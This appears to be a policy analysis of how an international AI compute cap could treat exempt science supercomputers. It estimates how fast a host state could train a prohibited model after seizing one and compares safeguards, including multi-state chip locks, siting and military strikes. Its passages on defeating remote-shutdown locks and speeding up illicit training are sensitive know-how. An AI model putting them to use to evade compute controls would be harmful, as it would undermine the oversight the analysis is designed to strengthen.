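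Reassembly time also depends on how many chips the run needs. The top row of the table probably makes the exemption look more important than it is, because a state that wanted to train at 10^24 FLOP would need to gather only a few hundred chips, which might take days. It might not need to gather any if the cap left chips in groups of 128 with fast links inside each group, since one group could finish such a run in three months without being moved.

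### Using both at once

A host would not have to choose between the exempt centre and its capped chips. It could start training at the centre on the first day and bring in the other chips once it had reassembled them. By then the centre would have done E × R chip-days of work. If W is the whole run in chip-days, the two clusters would share the remainder:

time = R + (W − E × R) / (E + A) = (W + A × R) / (E + A)

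The capped chips alone would take R + W/A, which is the same as (W + A × R) / A. The exempt centre therefore shortens breakout by the fraction E / (E + A), its share of all the chips the state could use. (This holds as long as the centre could not finish the whole run before the other chips were ready.)

Leading AI supercomputers already had more than 100,000 chips in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If a state could reassemble 100,000 H100s in six months, it would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP about 300 days after its decision. If it also had an exempt centre with 24,000 H100s, where it could start training immediately, it would finish in about 242 days, 58 days sooner, even though the centre alone would need 16 months. Sharing one run between distant sites loses some efficiency, but the state would still save 44 days if it moved the partly trained model to the new cluster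 and stopped using the centre. A 10-gigabit link can carry the 16 TB of a trillion-parameter model in training in less than four hours.

An exempt centre can therefore be worth seizing even if it is too small to finish first.

### Better algorithms and pooled centres

The 10^27 figure will fall over time. If the operations needed for a given level of ability keep falling threefold each year, a centre with 24,000 H100-equivalents could train a match for today's 10^27 model in 162 days a year from now, 54 days in two years' time and 18 days in three. The training time would drop below the six-month threshold about 11 months from now.

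If the MIRI draft's restrictions on research slowed improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the centre would cross the same line after nearly two and a half years. Progress also comes in jumps, and a ban might delay them but could not control when they happen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would immediately lower the break-even point for a 10^27 run from 64,000 H100-equivalents to about 8,900.

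Pooling centres has a similar effect. Three centres the size of JUPITER could finish a 10^27 run in 162 days, which is within the six-month reassembly time. One alone would take ten months longer than that limit. But the three would have to train one model across separate sites, and if that reduced their speed by a fifth, the run would take 203 days, which is also over the limit. It would also require three host governments to break the agreement together, or one government to host all three centres.

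### Further training of an existing model

All these figures assume the state trains a model from scratch. It could instead take a finished model and train it further, which needs far less computing. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are open, meaning anyone can download the parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using these open models. A government could also demand the latest models from companies on its territory.

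An exempt centre with 24,000 H100-equivalents would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 70 minutes and a hundred times that limit in five days. If the state had a copy of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, training it further with a tenth of that compute would take 49 days.

The danger of the resulting model is much less certain than the time needed to produce it. Further training can make a model better at particular tasks without giving it the abilities of a larger one, but there are hints that it can do more. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue the initial training of existing models, and that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came from more training of Fable 5.0 rather than a new run. Nesov infers this from published measurements of how well the models predict text. If the guess is right, a state that already had a good model could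 reach the next version in weeks.

Capping cluster size does not prevent this either. Sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, would reach the post-training limit in 73 days. The state could therefore do without an exempt centre, which would only save it those 73 days. The centre would matter for further training of about 10^25 FLOP or more, which would take 16 chips 20 years or more.

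### What the sums leave out

Besides chips, a state that wants to train a frontier AI has to collect and clean trillions of words of text, write or obtain the training software, and find people who have done this before. The centre probably has few staff who have trained a large language model.

Let P be the time all this preparation takes. If the state prepares while it reassembles its chips, the run starts after whichever takes longer, so the larger of P and R replaces R in the formula, and the larger of P and S replaces S. An exempt centre then brings the start forward only if reassembling the chips would take longer than the preparation. In the earlier example, if preparation also took six months, both clusters would start on the same day and the centre would save 23 days instead of 58.

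However, a government could prepare in secret on small legal computers well before it used the exempt centre. The whole effort would take just as long, but other states might not notice anything until the last stage.

**Experiments** come before the final run and can use more computing than it does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and that the same pattern appears at other companies. If a state's experiments used twice as much computing as the final run, a project ending in a 10^26 run at a JUPITER-sized centre would take 146 days instead of 49. A state copying a published method would need fewer experiments. Many experiments also fit on small clusters, so a state without an exempt centre could run them while it waited for its chips. This is another reason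 the centre's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

Utilisation could be well below half, because science machines have networks designed for simulations and their owners have not tuned them for training. Scher and colleagues describe 50 percent as "realistic but optimistic". On Perlmutter, the median chip activity in the largest jobs was around 20 percent. Chip activity is a slightly different measure from utilisation, but at 20 percent utilisation a 10^26 run on 24,000 H100-equivalents would take 122 days. Chips also fail during long runs, and each failure loses the work done since the model was last saved, plus the time to restart.

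In a fast-moving industry, a developer who starts a 16-month run may also be overtaken by one who starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI has used this reasoning to estimate the longest run that makes sense, and it attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times. Under an agreement that slowed everyone else down, a state would have less reason to wait for better chips and methods, and might accept a run that no company would start today.

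Most of what the tables omit would slow breakout, but better algorithms and further training would speed it up by larger factors, so the tables do not show the worst case.

### Exempt machines and the world's AI chips

The strongest counterargument is that exempt centres are tiny compared with the AI industry. If an agreement lets companies keep their large fleets of chips for inference (running finished models for users), a state that breaks out of the agreement will use those chips instead.

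Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives around 20 million. Computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the total may now be about 40 million. A centre the size of JUPITER has 0.06 percent of that. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, or the equivalent of one JUPITER about every 26 hours.

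(These counts are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that they compare chips by peak 8-bit speed, and that real performance can differ.)

| Site or fleet | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP if used as one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt centre the size of JUPITER | 24,000 | 16 months |
| Huawei's Horinger site, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 144 days |
| Anthropic-Amazon site, New Carlisle | About 700,000 | 17 days |
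| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Tennessee | About 1.2 million | 10 days |
| All computing used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | About 1.7 million | 7 days |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also puts it at 7 percent of the size of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The time given for OpenAI is a theoretical minimum because its computing is spread over many sites.

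The formula for combined use shows how strong the reply is. The MIRI draft leaves existing data centres in place under monitoring, so the reassembly time could be close to zero. A state with a million H100s already connected would need under 12 days for a 10^27 run, and adding an exempt centre with 24,000 H100s would save it less than seven hours. If the agreement had slowed the links between those million chips and the state needed a month to restore them, the exempt centre would save one day out of 42. Other plans would leave even more capacity in place. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal that lets dozens of companies keep training, slowly and with guardrails.

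If the large fleets survive with their networks intact, banning a science machine would barely lengthen breakout time. The states would do more for safety by monitoring the fleets or limiting how fast they grow. For this reason, the MIRI draft allows its Executive Council to cap yearly AI chip production.

But the reply does not cover every case, because the fraction E / (E + A) depends on the chips that the host state could seize, and most of the world's chips would be in other countries. Five American companies owned 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A small country that could reassemble only 5,000 H100s in six months would need almost seven years for a 10^27 run, or 14 months if it hosted a JUPITER-sized centre. On breakout time alone, the best host for an exempt centre is a country that already has a huge fleet of chips, although its rivals would be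 unlikely to agree.

The reply also fails under a strict cap that disperses or destroys the big clusters, because exempt centres would then hold most of the world's remaining breakout capacity. If existing chips and chip factories were gone, an exempt centre the size of JUPITER would cut the time to breakout from perhaps a decade to 16 months for a 10^27 run and to seven weeks for a 10^26 run.

### A limit on total exempt capacity

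States could limit exempt capacity by working backwards from the warning they want. Let D be the shortest breakout time they are willing to accept, which should be long enough for them to notice and respond. Let W be the chip-days in the smallest training run they want to guard against, and g the factor by which better algorithms might reduce it before the next review. If the capped chips cannot be reassembled within D, the exempt machines must not be able to finish the run alone:

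total exempt capacity ≤ W / (g × D)

If reassembly takes less time than D, the capped chips can do part of the work before the deadline, and this has to come out of the allowance:

total exempt capacity ≤ (W / g − A × (D − R)) / D

With a warning time of six months, a yearly review and threefold progress per year, the limit for a run of 10^27 FLOP is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, so states could license a machine like Frontier (14,600) but not one like JUPITER. For 10^26, the limit is 2,100, less than half the size of LUMI. Fugaku (2,170) is roughly at this limit, although it would train at half the assumed speed. States that based the limit on 10^26 would therefore have a strong reason to choose machines that are poorly suited to AI.

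For the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, the formula allows 21 H100-equivalents, which is too few for a useful science centre. A cap on exempt capacity can delay frontier training, but only inspection can enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

The allowance depends heavily on how well the rest of the agreement works. If a state could reassemble 100,000 H100s in five months instead of six, the allowance for a 10^27 run would fall from 21,000 to about 4,700. If reassembly took four months, it would fall to zero, because the capped chips alone could finish the run within the warning time. At that point states would gain more by slowing reassembly than by refusing exemptions to scientists.

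Reviewing the limit every year matters because 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP could soon be out of date. After the Anthropic figure came out, a reply to backslashN argued that secret projects would be easier than *AI 2040* assumes and that a pause could not last as long. States that had based their limit on Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have had to decide whether to divide it by five.

The total should include every exempt machine that one government, or a group of governments likely to act together, could seize. Under a cap of 16 H100s, researchers might need four or five centres the size of Frontier, or 58,000 to 73,000 H100-equivalents. That is about three times the limit for a 10^27 run. States could still provide this much compute by splitting it among three or four machines in countries that distrust one another, keeping each country below the limit. Climate teams would lose some speed because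 no single machine could hold the largest ICON run at full size, but ICON has simulated 92 days of climate per day of computing on 8,192 superchips.

The limit should be set in H100-equivalents at 8-bit speed, not in numbers of chips. If a centre replaced 24,000 superchips with the same number of Nvidia's Rubin chips, its capacity would grow to about 212,000 H100-equivalents, and a 10^27-operation training run would take 55 days instead of 16 months.

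## Preventing a host state from seizing an exempt centre

An inspector can report that soldiers have taken over an exempt centre, but can't make them leave. The other owners also need a way to stop the supercomputer before the host finishes training a prohibited AI.

### The race between training and response

After expelling the inspectors, the host has to switch the machine to AI training and finish the run. Meanwhile the other states have to notice the seizure, agree on a response and disable the machine. They succeed if:

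detection time + decision time + disabling time < switching time + training time

Suppose the centre has 24,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of JUPITER, and the host needs a week to switch it to AI training. The training times calculated earlier then give the other states these deadlines:

| Prohibited run | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP, perhaps further training of an existing model | 12 days |
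| 10^26 FLOP | 8 weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16 months |

The other states would need to disable the centre more than a few days before a training run ends, because the host can keep copying the partly trained model to another site. If they disable it four days before the end of a 10^26 FLOP run, the host already has a model with 92 percent of its training and could finish the rest on 1,000 H100s in about three months.

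An open seizure is easy to detect because the cameras stop transmitting and the inspectors either report that they have been expelled or stop reporting. A host that leaves the inspectors in place and deceives them may gain much more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, discusses a similar weakness in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). If auditors visited monthly, a developer could wait for them to leave and have a month before they returned. In 30 days, a centre the size of JUPITER could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an exempt centre needs inspectors who live nearby and work there every day.

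The decision may take the longest. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then call a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. These steps take about six days, plus the time the council takes to agree. This leaves about seven weeks to disable the machine for a 10^26 run, but only a day and a half for a 10^24 run.

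A challenge inspection needs consensus in the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of a centre on its own territory. Article XII of the draft provides a way around this by letting any member state take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, if there is credible evidence of a serious violation. States should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but may skip these in an emergency. The council reviews any Protective Actions afterwards.

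The draft also requires a state leaving the agreement to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A state that meant to use an exempt centre for AI training would presumably ignore this rule.

### Stopping the machine from abroad

The simplest form of remote shutdown is a command that tells the chips to stop. The host can defeat it by unplugging a network cable. It is safer to make the chips stop unless they keep receiving permission to run, because a host that cuts the connection then switches off its own machine. The remote "governor" in Anthony Aguirre's 2025 scheme is a lock of this kind. A version with start-up keys held by several states could work as follows:

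1. The manufacturer builds a timer into each chip, along with a public key for each owner state. A public key lets the chip check a signature but not forge one.
2. Once a day, the chip sends every owner a new random number.
3. An owner that is satisfied with the latest inspection signs the number with a private key, which it keeps at home.
4. The chip checks the signatures and resets its timer if there are enough of them. If the timer runs out, the chip stops.

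The random number prevents the host from collecting old permissions and using them again.

The owners must decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose there are five owners, and each independently fails to sign on 1 percent of days because of a fault or mistake. If the chips need all five signatures, any one owner can stop a seizure, but the centre will lose about 18 days a year to missing signatures. If four are enough, it will lose about one day every three years, but two owners would have to refuse to stop the machine, and a host could keep it running if three other owners signed.

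Permissions that lasted one day would run out while the host was still installing its training software. Even a host that had prepared everything in advance could perform only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in that day, which is twice the MIRI training limit but 2 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run.

Article VII of the MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method, which would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use inspectors could not verify. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block the shutdown of a centre on its own territory. Scher and colleagues mention two stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or manufacturers could fit new chips with locks that need continuing approval from several parties. With such a lock, the machine would stop if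 the parties disagreed.

Neither option is ready for a 24,000-chip centre. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that less secure chip controls could be available within months, while new chips with strong controls might take four years. They hope engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years. These estimates assume a state that tampers in secret and fears being caught. A host that has expelled the inspectors can open the chips and ruin hundreds of them while it looks for a weakness. A lock that could withstand a seizure would therefore probably take longer to develop.

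An imperfect lock could still delay the host if the host had to break it chip by chip. At an hour per chip, it would take 10 days to unlock 24,000 chips with 100 technicians working at all hours. A flaw in the lock's software would be worse, because the host could exploit it on every chip at once. A hacker who stole enough keys or found a back door could also use the lock to shut down legitimate research. Kokotajlo acknowledges the risk of hacking and back doors, and recommends combining electronic locks with careful siting.

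### Keeping parts, power or people in other countries

Some safeguards need no new technology. For example, the owners could keep the centre's spare parts abroad, though this would hardly slow a short training run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 interruptions over 54 days. Even if each one had required a new chip, Meta would have lost only 1.3 percent of its chips, and a host with similar losses could keep training without replacing them.

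**Electricity** from a neighbouring country would let that neighbour shut the centre down. However, the JUPITER supercomputer draws roughly 16 megawatts, which a host could replace with about ten large diesel generators. If the host bought them in advance, a power cut would delay it by only days.

The owners could also have the administrators run the machine from another country and keep its passwords there. A host that seized the machine would then have to erase its software and set it up again, which it would need to do anyway to install training software. A country with no large computers of its own might struggle to find engineers who could do this, but the United States or China would not. Any host could also try to coerce the staff who remained in the building.

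Together, these measures might add a few weeks to the switching time. That could matter a great deal for a small training run, which the host could otherwise finish within days, but much less for a run that takes 16 months.

### Where to put the centre

The MIRI draft requires large clusters to be accessible to inspectors, for example at sites they can reach within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. This would rule out remote deserts and closed military towns. Twelve hours is only about 1 percent of the eight-week deadline for a 10^26 run, so travel time should rarely decide the outcome. A host that has seized the centre can also turn inspectors away at the airport.

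The Coalition Technical Body could also make states gather their chips into fewer declared facilities. Scher and colleagues want this partly because chips in a few places are easier to disable, and a state that expects to lose them has less reason to cheat. They chose not to require sites away from cities because they expect other states could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby. An isolated building above ground would still be a sensible choice for an exempt centre, because an attacker could disable it with less force and its owners could more credibly threaten to do so.

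*AI 2040: Plan A* relies much more heavily on siting. The AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a story, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, then move their chips into licensed data centres and send auditors to each other's sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls these data centres "whitesites". It reports that the AI Futures Project expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be tracked down, and that the monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop. Unlike exempt science centres, whitesites would train advanced AI, openly and under agreed limits.

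Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, worries about what happens if the deal collapses after years of construction. He gives the example of two countries that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and agree to stop. By 2033 they would have far more chips, and might be only a month away. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the same criticism, and argues that the extra risk depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. A faster race could add little risk if AI was almost certain to cause human extinction anyway, but much more if the chance was 10 percent.

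The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the data centres its rival has built since the deal. One method is a lock on the chips that needs regular codes from the rival. The other is to put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States would try to capture the Canadian sites, and China would destroy its own chips to stop the Americans from taking them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The plan recommends this over missile strikes on data centres near Washington or Beijing, which could start a world war.

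The plan needs countries willing to host the data centres. Kokotajlo suggests they could receive money, jobs, a view into the data centres and perhaps part ownership, and told 80,000 Hours that another country could take Canada's place if Canadians refused. The plan also depends on compute destruction working. According to a summary by the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, co-author Thomas Larsen argues that building more data centres makes sense only if rapid growth has large benefits and both verification and compute destruction are reliable.

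A science centre that China and the United States owned jointly could not simply copy this arrangement. It would need a host that neither country controlled but both could reach, and somebody on site with the authority to destroy the chips. If that person hesitated, the first army to arrive would capture a working supercomputer. Each side's inspectors could have a device that permanently disabled the machine, but then either side could destroy it out of spite.

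### The threat of destruction

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which a former Obama-era national security adviser urges the United States to consider striking Chinese data centres before China reaches human-level AI. A treaty would not create the threat of such strikes, but it could define when states may carry them out. Under the MIRI draft, a state that takes a Protective Action must publish what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

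*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. It adds that either country could cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, China might do so because its own economy depended less on chips, or an unstable American president might do so on impulse. The critique also argues that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree with one another. One of the plan's writers replied that even a loosely structured deal would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

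These objections are serious for Plan A but weaker for a science centre. A country can lose a €500 million supercomputer without much harm to its economy, so a rival would gain little by destroying it for reasons unrelated to a seizure. The alarm is also clearer, because it depends on whether the host has let the inspectors in. But because losing the supercomputer is a small punishment, the threat of destruction will deter a seizure only if the host expects to lose the machine before training is complete.

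Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 is a precedent for attacking an inspected research site. The attack destroyed the reactor, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it, and Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret. Sabotage may be less likely than bombing to start a war. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Such an operation takes a long time to prepare, so the centre's owners would need to have it ready before any seizure.

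The last column of this table gives rough guesses at how long each safeguard would delay a capable host.

| Safeguard | Readiness | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | Simple versions are possible now | Minutes, if the host can cut the connection |
| Start-up keys held by several states | Needs development | Days if the host finds a flaw, otherwise months or more |
| Parts, power or staff abroad | Available now | Days to weeks |
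| Site within 12 hours of inspectors | Available now | None, but it speeds up detection |
| Site in a third country | Available now, if a country agrees | Depends on whether the owners destroy the chips in time |
| Sabotage or military strike | Available to a few states | Permanent if it succeeds |

### Inviolable premises

International organisations usually have inviolable premises, so the host's police, soldiers and court officers may not enter without permission. A 1946 convention gives the United Nations this protection and shields its property from seizure and "any other form of interference". CERN has similar protection under its host agreements. Inviolability would make seizing an exempt centre plainly illegal as soon as soldiers entered without permission, so the other owners would not have to prove what the host planned to do with the machine.

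Legal protection would not physically stop a host state's soldiers from entering a centre. Embassies are also legally inviolable, but in 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and the Iranian government endorsed the seizure. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but Iran held 52 of them for 444 days. In that time, a centre the size of JUPITER could complete nine-tenths of a 10^27-operation training run.

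Inviolability could also hinder attempts to stop misuse of the centre. If the host seized it, another government would need the organisation's consent to destroy the chips, because they would be the organisation's property. The official who could give consent, probably the Director-General, might be the host's prisoner. The centre would also stand on the host's territory, which the UN Charter protects against the use of force. If the host were honest but rogue staff began training an AI, the local police would need the Director-General's permission to go in and stop them, even if the Director-General were one of them.

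The founding treaty could deal with much of this in advance by classifying remote shutdown as part of the centre's normal operation, giving inspectors a permanent right of entry, and naming a deputy abroad who could lift the immunity if the Director-General was out of contact for 24 hours. Article XII of the MIRI draft goes further by having members agree not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression. Lawyers might still dispute whether a state can consent to being bombed at an unspecified future date, and a host that had broken the rest of the treaty would certainly dispute it.

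### Iraq in 1990 and Zaporizhzhia in 2022

A host state might seize an exempt centre much as Iraq planned to divert its research reactor fuel to a bomb. The fuel was highly enriched uranium from France and the Soviet Union, and IAEA inspectors checked it about twice a year. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract about 25 kilograms of this uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. It meant to have the bomb by April 1991.

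The inspectors visited in November 1990 and correctly found all the fuel in place, but they did not discover the plan to use it before they could respond. The American-led coalition then bombed and damaged the nuclear site in January 1991, before Iraq had recovered any bomb material from the fuel. The schedule was probably unrealistic in any case, because Iraq had not finished designing a weapon. The IAEA learned the full story only in 1995, after the official in charge of the programme defected.

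It was therefore the war over Kuwait, rather than inspection, that stopped the crash programme. The coalition's first air raids came 168 days after the invasion. A centre the size of JUPITER could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Iraq also had to do difficult chemistry and build a bomb after taking the fuel, whereas the host of an exempt centre would already have a working machine. The owners can't count on a similar delay, so they need to prepare their response in advance.

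In March 2022, Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, after a fight that set fire to a building on the site. The plant was under IAEA inspection. Russia wanted control of the plant and the surrounding territory, and there is no sign that it wanted the nuclear material for weapons, so the episode is little help in estimating how soon a state could make a weapon after a seizure. It does show that the presence of inspected nuclear material may not deter an army.

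The IAEA lost its remote data connection to the plant within days. An IAEA team reached the site on 1 September, 181 days after the capture, and inspectors have been stationed there since. They have reported on the plant's safety but have no power to return it to Ukraine. Ukrainian staff kept the plant running under Russian orders, and Russian forces detained its director for several days. Russia was an invader rather than the host, but an exempt centre in a weak country could fall to a neighbour in the same way. This is a drawback of choosing a host that poses no threat itself.

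### One large centre or several small ones

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, written by advisers to the US State Department including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, was an early plan for shared international facilities. The report argued that inspectors were unlikely to stop states from diverting nationally controlled nuclear plants to weapons production, so it proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Those plants would still have to stand on some state's territory, and that state might seize them.

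The report therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several states. If one state seized those on its soil, the seizure would warn the others of its intentions, and they would not be at a disadvantage because they would have similar plants on their own soil. A revised American version of the plan, which would have removed the veto over punishing violators, failed at the United Nations after Soviet opposition, and nobody ever tested the idea.

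The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries, so that a seizure would warn other states and leave them with plants of their own. The seizure of an exempt computing centre would warn other states just as well, but they could not safely respond in kind. In 1946, they could have built their own bombs, which might have deterred the first state from using its bombs. If they responded to the seizure of an exempt centre by training AIs in theirs, they would start the race that the cap was meant to prevent, and a second uncontrolled AI would not protect them from the first. Spreading exempt centres among countries therefore helps mainly by making each centre smaller, so that training a dangerous model there would take longer.

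Suppose researchers need 72,000 H100-equivalents in total, enough for the four or five Frontier-sized centres estimated earlier for a cap of 16 H100s. The table assumes that switching takes a week and, for illustration, that each host has a 1 percent chance per year of seizing its centre.

| Layout | Time for one host to finish a 10^26 run | The same, if better algorithms cut the run to a third | Chance of a seizure somewhere in a year |
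|---|---|---|---|
| 1 centre of 72,000 | 23 days | 12 days | 1% |
| 4 centres of 18,000 | 72 days | 29 days | 4% |
| 10 centres of 7,200 | 170 days | 61 days | 10% |

If the other states need 60 days to respond, a single large centre fails the test. Four centres pass until algorithms improve, and ten still pass after that, but only by a day. Seizures would be more common with ten centres, but the other states would have time to stop each one. The calculation assumes that hosts do not pool their machines and that no invader captures several neighbouring centres at once.

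Small centres are also more expensive to protect. Each needs its own inspectors, guards and host agreement, and dishonest insiders could look for a weak point at any of the ten sites. Some simulations would take longer. On 7,200 superchips, the 30-year climate simulation would take about 135 days instead of 75, and the largest materials simulations would not fit.

The right number of sites therefore depends on how quickly the owners can stop the machines after a seizure. If shared keys could reliably do this within a day, the owners could put most of the computing in one or two large centres. Until such keys exist, several smaller centres in countries that distrust one another are safer.
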